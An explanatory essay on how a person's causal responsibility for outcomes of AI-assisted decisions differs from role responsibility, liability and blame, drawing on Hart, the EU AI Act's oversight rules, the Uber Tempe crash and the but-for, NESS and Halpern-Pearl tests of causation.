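# Causal responsibility of humans for the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, and how it differs from role responsibility and liability

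## What it can mean to be responsible for an outcome

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do contributed to it. This is hard to establish when the person decides with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the system may supply the evidence, recommend a course of action or carry out part of it. If the result is bad, an investigator has to work out what the person contributed. People also use "responsible" to mean that something was a person's job, that the person must pay for the outcome or that they deserve blame for it, but these are separate questions.

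In a hypothetical case, an AI system flags a patient's scan as suspicious. The doctor reading the scan overrules the AI and clears the patient, who turns out to have cancer.

Asking whether the doctor was responsible can mean five different things. One is whether reading the scan was her job, which the hospital's rota would show. Another is whether her decision left the patient worse off, which depends on medical facts that the story leaves out, such as how fast the tumour grew and whether earlier treatment would have worked better. A court would ask whether she or the hospital owes the patient compensation. The patient may care more about whether she deserves blame, which depends largely on why she overruled the alert. A colleague who remembers that she had a high fever that day may wonder whether she was fit to judge anything. These questions could easily have different answers. For example,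 reading the scan could have been her job, and she could have been fit to do it, yet she might owe no compensation and deserve no blame, even if her decision left the patient worse off.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Whether they should have resigned depends on what the resignations were for. A chief executive can resign because running the bank was their job, even if nobody believes they personally dismissed the warning.

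### Hart's sea captain

The usual way of sorting these questions comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who published it in 1967 and reprinted it a year later in *Punishment and Responsibility*. Hart told a story about a ship's captain in which the meaning of "responsible" keeps changing. The captain was responsible for keeping everyone on board safe, but he drank heavily each night of his final voyage and was responsible for the ship's sinking. People said he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He maintained that exceptional winter storms were responsible, but a criminal court found him responsible for his negligence. A civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for many deaths.

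In a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, Karin Boxer identifies the sense of each "responsible" in the story. The captain's charge over his passengers is role-responsibility. His drinking and the storms are both candidates for causal responsibility. The doctors were speaking of capacity-responsibility. The verdicts of the two courts, and the moral verdict, all belong to what Hart called liability-responsibility, which has a legal and a moral variety. Hart therefore has four senses, while Douer and Meyer list five (role, causal, liability, moral and capacity) because they limit "liability" to the legal variety and list the moral variety separately. The longer list is more useful for the doctor's case, where the court and the patient may well reach different answers.

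One use of "responsible" fits awkwardly into either list. Hart also says that the captain behaved irresponsibly and was not "a responsible person". He treats this use as a branch of role-responsibility, on the ground that a responsible person takes duties seriously. Boxer objects that the grammar doesn't fit role-responsibility. The opposite of a responsible parent is an irresponsible one, but the opposite of the officer responsible for the cargo is just someone who isn't responsible for it. Someone can be legally responsible for cargo, but nobody is "legally a responsible parent". The objection seems right. Vincent's *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts* distinguishes six concepts. According to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, one of them is virtue-responsibility, which covers this use, and another is outcome-responsibility, the relation of a murderer to the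 murder. This section sets virtue-responsibility aside, because a doctor with a spotless record may still have cleared a patient who had cancer.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, working at about the same time as Hart, distinguished ten or eleven senses of responsibility, according to Gardner's *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008). Gardner thinks a little pruning would have reduced these to Hart's four or five. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply Hart's scheme to AI with only four senses, because they assume that the people involved have the relevant capacities. The exact number matters less than keeping to one sense throughout an argument, and Gardner complains that writers on responsibility were often at cross-purposes even with themselves.

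### The five senses in the doctor's case

The phrase "your job, your doing, your liability, your fault," from Tognazzini's (2013) encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, covers all of the five senses except capacity.

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a person's position. Hart understood "position" broadly. If two friends on a climbing expedition agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility, though no institution appointed them. He was less sure about small chores. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a duty to do it, but few people would call it one of his responsibilities. The doctor's role responsibility is to report on the scan and, depending on the hospital's rules, to consider the AI's flag before she signs. She had that responsibility before she opened the image, and would have had it even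 if the scan had been clean.

In this case, the doctor may be causally responsible for the delay in finding the cancer and whatever harm the delay did, but not for the cancer itself. Porter and colleagues set a low threshold for causal responsibility. A person must be *a* cause of the outcome, but need not be the only or most important one. Several contributors can meet that threshold at once. If the doctor had learned to distrust the system from months of false alarms, those alarms could be a cause of the delay alongside her own decision.

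Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can punish someone for an outcome or make them pay compensation for it. If the patient sues and wins, the doctor, the hospital or both might be liable. Courts have their own tests for liability, which differ between areas of law.

To be morally responsible is to be properly open to praise or blame. Suppose the doctor studied the area that the AI had marked and had decent grounds for taking it to be an old scar, or suppose she dismissed the alert unread because she wanted to go to lunch. The patient fares the same either way, but most people would judge her very differently in the two cases. As Gardner reads him, Hart held that a person who is open to blame in this sense meets a certain range of the conditions for blame, most of them psychological, and that whether she meets the others is a separate question. So the doctor can be morally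 responsible for overruling the alert even if she turns out to have had a good reason.

Capacity responsibility is having the abilities that blame presupposes, which Hart listed as "understanding, reasoning, and control of conduct". It describes the person more than the outcome, and it comes in degrees. Hart pointed out that illness can diminish it without removing it, and the fever in the doctor's case raises the question of whether hers was diminished. Gardner thinks Hart undersold the idea by treating it as little more than a set of psychological traits. For Gardner, the central ability is answering for oneself. A capable doctor can give her reasons for clearing the patient, even if they are terrible, whereas a delirious doctor could only describe what had happened to her.

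### How the senses come apart

A storm that sinks a ship is causally responsible for the loss, but it had no duty to the passengers, and it makes no sense to sue it or resent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket that is responsible for a car breaking down. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system is in a similar position. It can cause things, and engineers can give it tasks, but it has no moral or legal duties and cannot be liable or blameworthy.

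People can cause harm without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* mentions young children, who can cause an outcome before they have the abilities moral responsibility requires. It also describes an adult who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. Her ignorance counts against blaming her.

Liability can fall on someone who did nothing. Under vicarious liability an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, and as Gardner notes, the employer need not have contributed to it at all. In the doctor's case the hospital might owe compensation although no manager had any connection with the scan. An insurance company may even have to pay for storm damage to a house, though it did not cause the damage and nobody committed a wrong. Gardner takes this as a sign that "liability" is too broad a word for what Hart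 had in mind. Hart would have classed the insurer's duty to pay as role responsibility.

Role responsibility does not require an outcome. A guard who watches a warehouse overnight is responsible for it until morning, even if there is no loss to explain, pay for or blame on anyone.

A person can be responsible for an outcome in some senses but not others. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He caused the breakage, and most people think he owes her something, but he is not at fault. If he had swept the vase off the shelf out of spite, he would be causally, legally and morally responsible for the breakage.

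Because "responsible" has all these senses, a finding in one sense is easily mistaken for a finding in another. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the health service in England, advising people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because readers strongly associate it with blame and liability. Porter and colleagues instead advise keeping the word and remembering that causing a harm is never sufficient for blame or liability. That seems better, because an investigator who may not say what caused a missed cancer will have trouble preventing another.

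### Looking back and looking ahead

Responsibility can be retrospective, concerning an outcome that has already happened, or prospective, concerning what someone must do, or is likely to contribute, in the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a doctor is responsible for prescribing the right drugs and the patient for taking them correctly. These are prospective responsibilities, which exist even if nothing has gone wrong. If the patient then falls ill from the wrong drug, the question of who was responsible is retrospective.

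Role responsibility usually concerns the future, while legal and moral responsibility for an outcome concern the past, because the outcome has to happen first. Capacity can concern either, but after an event what matters is whether the person had the abilities at the time. Hart noticed that verb tense often shows which sense is meant. Saying that a living captain *was* responsible for a wreck means that he caused it, while saying that he *is* responsible for it means that he is still answerable for it.

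Causal responsibility can be assessed prospectively, for future events, or retrospectively, for a past one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) presents a prospective model, which estimates how much a human will contribute on average, over many future events, to the results of a given system. A designer needs this estimate to compare two systems. It does not show how much a person contributed to a single past event, for which Douer and Meyer later developed separate measures. The two kinds of assessment can differ. For example, a hospital might learn that doctors using its AI seldom change the result, and still find that one doctor's decision to overrule it changed the outcome for a particular patient.

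The two directions affect each other. People tend to hold a captain responsible for a shipwreck because the ship's safety was in his charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who disagree about someone's duties will also disagree about blame. Two of the doctor's colleagues could accept every fact about the scan, the alert and the delay and still disagree about whether the doctor is to blame. If only one believes that a flag from the AI obliges a doctor to seek a second opinion, better evidence about causation would not settle their disagreement.

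### The decision and its outcome

We can ask what the doctor was responsible *for*, as well as in what sense she was responsible. Porter and colleagues separate decisions, actions and omissions from their consequences. The doctor decided that the scan was clear, signed a report and ordered no further tests. These were her decision, action and omission, however much the AI influenced them. The late diagnosis was a consequence, which the tumour's growth also helped to cause.

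Many philosophers hold that responsibility for a consequence derives from responsibility for the act that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a version of this principle from Carolina Sartorio, in which a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for a second if the first caused the second and the person knew or should have known that it was likely to. Any of these conditions can fail. For example, if a doctor misreads a scan but the tumour was already untreatable that day, the doctor is responsible for the misreading but not for the patient's death, because the misreading did not cause it.

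An outcome can depend on chance as well as on the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls luck in how things turn out "resultant luck". Suppose a second doctor sees an identical image with an identical flag and clears the patient for identical reasons, but this patient is healthy. Only the first doctor contributed to a late diagnosis, and philosophers have long disputed whether such a difference makes her more to blame. They usually discuss the question using two assassins, one of whom misses because a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Some say that the successful assassin is more blameworthy, since only he killed anyone. Others reply that the two had the same aims and made the same attempt, so a passing bird cannot make one of them morally better. Both sides agree that only the successful assassin caused a death.

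A bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision. Douer and Meyer score how reasonable a choice was by what the person knew when making it. They have a practical reason to do so, because many warning systems produce large numbers of false alarms. Staff in intensive care units hear so many alarms requiring no response that "alarm fatigue" has become a recognised problem, and banks' anti-fraud systems flag many honest transactions. Whether the doctor was reasonable to overrule the AI depends on how often such flags are right, how the image looked to her, and how the harm of a missed cancer compares with that of a needless biopsy, not on what the patient turned out to have.

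### An alert, a recommendation, and a system that acts unless stopped

In an AI-assisted decision, a person works with an AI system that supplies information, a recommendation or part of the action. Douer and Meyer divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do some or all of the work at each stage. When a person and a machine do the work together, engineers call this shared control.

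An alert belongs to the early stages because it draws attention to something, as the flag on the scan does, but leaves the choice open. A recommendation extends to the third stage because it names an action. For example, the system might advise a biopsy, and the doctor would accept or reject the advice. In both cases, nothing happens to the patient until a person acts.

Other systems act unless a person stops them. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets the goals, watches the system and steps in only if necessary. Automatic emergency braking leaves less room to intervene, since the car may brake before the driver can do anything. Douer and Meyer put the human contribution at zero when the car brakes without the driver's involvement. That is fair for the braking itself, but a driver who had been speeding would still have contributed to any collision.

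In one version of the doctor's case, the AI books biopsies by itself and the doctor can cancel them. If she cancels this patient's booking, she overrules the machine by an act, much as in the original case. But if the system wrongly books nothing and she never opens the file, any causal responsibility she has for the missed cancer rests on an omission.

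## What a person's role settles and what it leaves open

If the doctor never opened the file, a complaint against her would start from her job, because opening it was her task. A role settles whose task something was, and often who must explain what went wrong. It leaves open whether anything the doctor did or failed to do changed what happened to the patient.

### Where a role's duties come from

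A role can carry duties because someone assigned them, a profession expects them or the law imposes them. The doctor has duties of all three kinds. She was on the rota to read that day's scans, her profession has standards for reading them, and the law of negligence requires her to take as much care as a reasonable doctor would. Some legal duties are stricter. Porter and colleagues point out that a person under an absolute duty must meet it whatever the effort, time or cost.

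Porter and colleagues also suggest thinking of role responsibility as a responsibility to *be* causally responsible for certain things. A hospital that makes a doctor the final decision-maker presumably wants her judgement to affect the result, but her role does not show that it did. Suppose the hospital sends her so many scans that she signs whatever the AI proposes. Her name is on every report, yet the patients would have had the same reports without her. Douer and Meyer point out that, for intelligent systems in general, allocating duties to a person does not establish how that person's actions influenced the outcome. The doctor may still have contributed to a missed cancer by failing to check. That depends on whether a proper check would have found the cancer, and her job title is not evidence about whether it would have.

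### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

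Neither duty applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A scan-reading system sold as a medical device would normally fall in the second group. The regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts most systems that are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Even without such changes, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

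A hospital could comply fully and still have a trained overseer, with authority to overrule the system, who never looks at the scans. The IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume that is enough. A chart shows who had the job, but the system's logs would be better evidence of what the overseer did. Article 26 requires organisations to keep these logs for at least six months, but a missed cancer can easily take longer than that to come to light.

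### Four tests of a fair role

People can be given roles they should not have. Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for judging whether a duty has been assigned appropriately. The duty should be clear, since vague duties are hard to perform. It should suit its context, so that effort goes where the potential harm is greatest. The person must be able to carry it out with the abilities and support they have. And it should not conflict with their other duties, as it would if an engineer had to neglect a product's safety to deliver it on time.

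A driver who switches on a car's self-driving mode might have to agree to take back control immediately whenever necessary. This agreement does not settle who is supposed to notice when that is. If the car gives no warning, the driver has to watch the road as closely as if they were driving. The duty is meant to prevent serious harm, but it relies on the driver alone, after they have had nothing to do for some time. It may also conflict with what the manufacturer has told the driver, if the advertisements promised a chance to answer email on the way to work.

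The most obvious problem with instructing a driver to take over instantly is that the driver often can't. Porter and colleagues call instantaneous takeover unrealistic and note that drivers often have too little time to take over effectively. A driver has to look up, work out what is happening and choose a response, while a car at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres every second. A driver who fails has still failed at their own task, but the failure was predictable, and whoever wrote the instruction should have to answer for that.

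### The nearest human

In practice, the driver often takes all the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for failures elsewhere in the system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. According to Porter and colleagues, this happens partly because the operator's failure to step in is the easiest part of the events to see. The operator's job was also to be the last safeguard, so people are tempted to conclude that the operator alone is at fault.

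The legal counterpart is the "liability sink". The nearest human is often the easiest to sue, and so may end up with all the liability. Porter and colleagues describe a clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation in a complex case and risks being the only one liable, though the system was at fault. They mention a proposal that, until the law on defective products changes, hospitals should use only tools that present information and make no recommendations. That would probably not help the doctor who overruled the flag, because her system recommended nothing and she was still the last person who could have caught the cancer.

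Both terms imply that the operator has taken more than their share of the blame. Showing this requires knowing what the operator contributed, because the nearest human can also be at fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

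Much of what went wrong in those seconds resulted from the design. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported from the NTSB's findings that the system had no provision for jaywalkers, and Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the system reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and lost the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would be in the car's path. When it finally detected an imminent collision, it did not brake hard, because Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking. The design relied on the safety driver to intervene, but the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that it included no means of alerting her.

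The safety driver had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip, and video from inside the car showed her looking down towards it for an extended period as the car approached Herzberg. She looked up about one second before impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked only afterwards. *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2018) reports that she told investigators she was monitoring the self-driving system and not looking at a phone. The NTSB, however, found that she had spent 34% of her time in the car glancing at her phone, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

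The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system. It also listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that sets in when a machine usually works. METRO Magazine adds that managers could review the drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and that Uber had removed the second operator who used to ride in the car. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state transport department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

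Only the safety driver faced a criminal penalty. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Porter and colleagues use the case as their real-world example of a liability sink, though they accept that she had been negligent.

SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators found an alert driver would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, so the Uber test driver's inattention very probably contributed to the death. Uber's design did too. The company told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If both findings are right, either an attentive driver or better software would probably have saved Herzberg. The choice of whom to prosecute was unfair, but the finding that the driver contributed seems correct.

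The case also shows why Porter and colleagues' criterion of achievability includes support as well as ability. An attentive person could have done what the job required in those few seconds. Staying attentive for a whole shift is much harder, and Uber left her to do it alone, in a car that would not alert her, with managers who seldom checked.

### The resignations at UBS

In Tempe the penalty fell on the person nearest the event, but after UBS's trading loss in 2011, several of the consequences fell on people far senior to the trader. Douer and Meyer regard the trader, a director on the bank's Global Synthetic Equities team in London, as mainly at fault, but the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned because of the unheeded warning.

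What the chief executive contributed to the loss depends on whether the warning reached him, whether he had shaped the department that ignored it, and whether acting on it would have stopped the trading in time. These people resigned because of the positions they held, so their resignations are not evidence on any of these points.

Douer and Meyer use this example to ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turned out to be right. They doubt it, and their doubts are persuasive in the case of the employee who handles the alert, because false alerts are common and an employee who acts on one may lose a supervisor's trust. But this defence concerns whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning, and a chief executive may have grounds to resign even if nobody below him behaved unreasonably.

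### Answering for an outcome without fault

The philosopher Robert Adams defends this way of thinking in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* (2014). His main example is Ed, a building contractor who agrees to finish a college dormitory by 15 August. Ed plans prudently, but an unlikely run of strikes, accidents and bad weather hits his suppliers, and the building is late. Although Ed has done nothing wrong, Adams thinks he owes the college an explanation and an apology, and may have to accept a lower payment however good the explanation is.

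Ed promised a finished building because the college needed one, and "I'll do the best I can" would have been "not more than half a promise". By making decisions about the project, he also took ownership of their risks and of any bad outcomes that followed from those risks. Adams does not define responsibility for an outcome by what the person caused, or treat it as a ground for blame. He points out that people can pay an insurer to take over much of this kind of burden, though no policy would protect them from prosecution for a crime.

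People sometimes agree to unfair terms, so a signature is not enough to make such an arrangement fair. Adams thinks Ed's contract is fair because Ed chooses the subcontractors, sets the schedule and has a reasonable chance of profit. It would be unfair for him to keep the gains when things went well and leave the college with all the losses when they didn't. The building is also worth less to the college if students can't move in when term begins.

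In his 2016 article *Role Responsibility*, the legal scholar Peter Cane similarly argues that the role responsibility of people in public institutions rests on their authority and power, not on their physical and mental capacities. On this view, a government minister can answer for a mistake by an official they have never met, because the minister had the authority to direct the department. Cane observes that ministers take credit for what others do in their name, so it seems fair that they should also accept some of the blame.

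So accepting a role can justify making a person answer for something they barely influenced, provided the role came with real control and some share of the benefits. They may have to explain, apologise, help repair the damage and perhaps resign. Accepting the role can't justify blame, which Adams deliberately leaves out of his argument, and it isn't evidence that the person caused anything. There is also a risk that a prominent resignation will satisfy everyone before anybody finds out why the warning went unheeded.

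By this standard, the UBS chief executive had good reason to resign. He had authority over the whole bank, including the people who ignored the warning, and he stood to gain when it did well. The safety driver in Tempe had no comparable authority. She could fairly answer for failing to watch the road, but she had not designed the software or decided that one operator per car was enough. Adams argues that when someone's project makes other people's ordinary mistakes far more harmful, it is fair for that person to bear some of the burden. Looking at a phone for a third of the trip is worse than an ordinary mistake, but some lapse of attention was bound to happen on Uber's test drives, and Uber had made such lapses dangerous.

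The doctor falls somewhere between the two. She had the authority to overrule the flag, and the patient was counting on her to read the scan properly, so she owes the patient an explanation even if the tumour was already untreatable and her decision changed nothing. But if she had stopped trusting the system because of its false alarms, or was hurrying because the hospital had given her too many scans, the supplier and the hospital owe an explanation too.

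## When a human decision counts as a cause of the outcome

The doctor may owe the patient an explanation whether or not her decision changed the outcome. To determine whether it did, lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Michael Moore's *Causation in the Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as by far the dominant explicit test in Anglo-American criminal and tort law.

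### The but-for test

The investigator first has to specify the harm. Suppose the cancer was diagnosed eight months late and the patient later died. The doctor could have caused the late diagnosis without causing the death. Next, the investigator works out what would have happened if the doctor had followed the alert. She would have ordered a biopsy, the needle would probably have reached the tumour, and the laboratory would probably have recognised it. If so, her decision not to follow the alert was a but-for cause of the delay. It was a but-for cause of the death only if treatment eight months earlier would have saved the patient.

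Such claims are hard to prove. Moore gives the example of someone who destroys the life preserver on a tug. When a crewman falls overboard and drowns, nobody can be sure that a shipmate would have thought to use the life preserver, thrown it in time and got it within his reach.

The investigator also has to choose an alternative to compare with the doctor's decision. Instead of clearing the patient, the doctor might have ordered a biopsy that week, or a second scan in six months, which would have saved only two months. The flag did not specify an action, so "following" it could mean either.

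The same test applies to the AI system. The doctor would have cleared the patient even without the flag, so the flag was not a but-for cause of the delay. The system's earlier false alarms may have been a but-for cause, if she would have heeded the flag without them.

An act can make a difference to the outcome even if the fault in it does not. Moore mentions a speeding train that was hit by a falling tree. The train was under the tree because of its exact speed, not because it was speeding, since it would also have escaped at most other speeds above the limit. If the doctor spent only twenty seconds on the scan, but a careful reading would have led to the same report, then her decision to clear the patient caused the delay and her haste did not.

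But-for causes are also very numerous. Moore suggests that Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. The doctor's parents were certainly necessary for the missed cancer. An investigator can usually ignore such causes. A more serious problem is that the but-for test can miss causes that matter.

### Two approvals for one payment

Suppose a company's system releases a payment if either a clerk or an AI approves it. A fraudster submits an invoice, the clerk and the AI approve it at the same moment, and the payment goes out. It would still have gone out if only one of them had approved it. Neither approval is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, so it looks as if neither caused it.

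Philosophers call this overdetermination. Their standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have been enough. Courts refuse to conclude that neither fire caused the damage, and it would be just as wrong to conclude that neither the clerk nor the AI caused the outcome.

The usual remedy is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that act. The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* explains that he built on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie and on a largely identical test by Hart and Tony Honoré. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) defines a set as sufficient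 if its conditions guarantee the outcome whatever happens outside the set.

The clerk's approval, the rule that one approval is enough, and money in the account together guarantee the payment, whatever the AI does. Without the clerk's approval, the other two conditions don't guarantee it, because the AI might also refuse. The clerk's approval is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, and so a cause. The AI's approval is a cause for the same reason, as part of a different set. A larger set containing both approvals would still be sufficient without one of them, but the test requires only one set in which the approval is necessary.

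Now suppose the company changes the rule so that both must approve. A refusal by either would have stopped the payment, so each approval is a but-for cause. Each also passes the NESS test, this time as part of the same sufficient set. The clerk does the same thing under both rules and may not know which one is in force.

Whether a decision counts as a cause also depends on when it is made. Suppose one approval is enough, the AI approves at nine o'clock, the money leaves at once, and the clerk approves at five past. Only the AI's approval caused the payment, although the clerk's judgement was just as poor. The but-for test does not count the AI's approval as a cause, because the clerk would have released the payment five minutes later if the AI had refused. The NESS test gives the right result, because no payment was waiting when the clerk approved, so the clerk's approval was not part of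 any set of conditions sufficient to release it.

Porter and colleagues recommend the NESS test for both people and AI systems. The test has wide support among legal scholars. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) wrote that most legal scholars thought Wright's analysis improved on Hart and Honoré's. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) reports that courts increasingly accept the test once they know of it.

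### The Halpern-Pearl approach

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another method, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) explains and revises. The first step is to list the variables. For the payment, C is 1 if the clerk approves, A is 1 if the AI approves, and P is 1 if the payment goes through; each is otherwise 0. Equations then describe how the variables depend on one another. If one approval is enough, P = max(C, A), so P is 1 whenever C or A is 1. If both are necessary, P = min(C, A), so P is 1 only when C and A are both 1.

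An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it. The but-for test is whether setting C to 0 changes P to 0. It does when both approvals are necessary, but P stays at 1 when one approval is enough. Halpern and Pearl deal with cases like this by letting the investigator hold some facts fixed while changing others.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why it helps to hold some facts fixed. A bank checks men's credit scores but rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan and is rejected. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if her credit had been better, the bank would still have rejected her as a woman, so neither her sex nor her credit is a but-for cause. But she never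 actually failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change only her sex, she gets the loan, so her sex was the cause.

What the method implies about the clerk depends on the version. The original lets the investigator imagine that the AI refused, even though it approved. The payment then depends on the clerk, so the clerk's approval is a cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply the same reasoning to an election won 11–0. No single vote made a difference, but each would have if five of the others had gone the other way. (They also use the number of such changes to give each cause a numerical degree.)

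Halpern's 2015 version is stricter, because the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. The AI did approve, so the investigator can no longer assume it refused when testing the clerk's decision alone. Changing the clerk's decision alone doesn't stop the payment, but changing both decisions does. The two approvals together are therefore the cause, and the clerk's is "part of a cause". Halpern sees an advantage in this, since it distinguishes a payment that needed one approval from a payment that needed both. He also says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his definition, so the clerk's approval may still be a cause in the ordinary sense.

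Adding detail to the causal model can also change which approvals count as causes. Suppose the investigator adds variables for whether the clerk's approval alone released the payment, whether the AI's alone did, and whether both did together. In this case both did. If the investigator holds fixed that neither approval released the payment alone, removing the clerk's approval stops the payment. The clerk's approval is therefore a cause in its own right, and so is the AI's by the same reasoning. But if the investigator adds only the variable for release by the AI alone, the clerk's approval is a cause and the AI's is not even part of one.

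Halpern regards the dependence of causal findings on the chosen model as a feature, because the choice of variables shows what the investigator cares about. In a dispute over a loss, it is a weakness, because the AI's supplier could choose a model in which its product is not a cause. Anyone who relies on such an analysis should therefore have to publish the model with the finding.

Beckers shows that both methods can give strange answers. His examples involve assassins and a prisoner, but the same problem can arise in an office. Suppose a payment needs only one approval and the AI always decides first. This time the AI refuses and the clerk approves. The refusal left the payment waiting, which allowed the clerk's approval to release it. An investigator who traces NESS causes link by link will conclude that the AI's refusal caused the payment, which is absurd. Beckers avoids this by also requiring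 that the AI had an alternative that would not have caused the payment by the same route or part of it. Its only alternative was to approve, which would have caused the payment more directly, so the refusal doesn't count as a cause.

Suppose an AI drafts a harmful payment and a clerk declines to send it. Because the clerk declined, a supervisor makes the payment by hand, without using the draft. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the AI's draft is still part of a cause, because changing both the AI's decision to draft and the clerk's decision to decline would have prevented the payment. The NESS test correctly does not count the draft as part of a cause.

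Urbaniak and colleagues point out that checking every combination of facts to hold fixed becomes unmanageable in large causal models. An investigator can model a clerk, an alert and an approval rule this way, but not everything that happens inside a modern AI system.

### Failing to stop a machine

In the version of the doctor's case where the system wrongly books no biopsy and she never opens the file, her inaction can still be a but-for cause of the outcome. The investigator has to ask whether she would have ordered a biopsy if she had opened the file. In the original case, she looked at the flagged image and cleared the patient. If she would have done the same here, she neglected her duty, but her neglect did not change the outcome.

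In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright explains that an omission can contribute to a result when a process that would have prevented the result fails because something it needed was missing. Human oversight of an AI is such a process. To prevent harm, the overseer has to notice the problem, understand it and decide to act, and the controls have to work in time.

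An omission can be a cause only if there was enough time to act. By the time the safety driver in Tempe looked up, it was probably too late to save Elaine Herzberg, so the driver's failure to brake at that point probably did not cause the death. The driver's earlier failure to watch the road was the relevant omission. If an overseer has no usable time to act, the investigator should look instead at the decision to rely on an overseer.

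It is more controversial whether an omission counts as a cause only if the person also had a duty to act. Any other radiologist in the hospital could have opened the patient's file and ordered a biopsy. If every such omission is a cause, they all caused the late diagnosis. Moore notes that, by the same reasoning, the Armada also lost because no Martian spaceships came to help it.

One solution is an extension of Halpern's method, developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which the investigator ignores imagined situations that are less normal than what happened. An uninvolved radiologist would not normally open the file, so her failure to open it doesn't count as a cause, while the failure of the doctor on duty, who normally would, still can. Duties affect which omissions count because they affect what people normally do.

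In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright (2001) insists on separating duty from causal contribution, which seems better for an investigation. The uninvolved radiologist's omission had the same effect on the patient as the doctor's. The doctor's duty explains why people complain about her and not about him. If investigators removed everyone without a duty from the list of causes, they could easily miss a night when the hospital had assigned nobody to check the AI's bookings.

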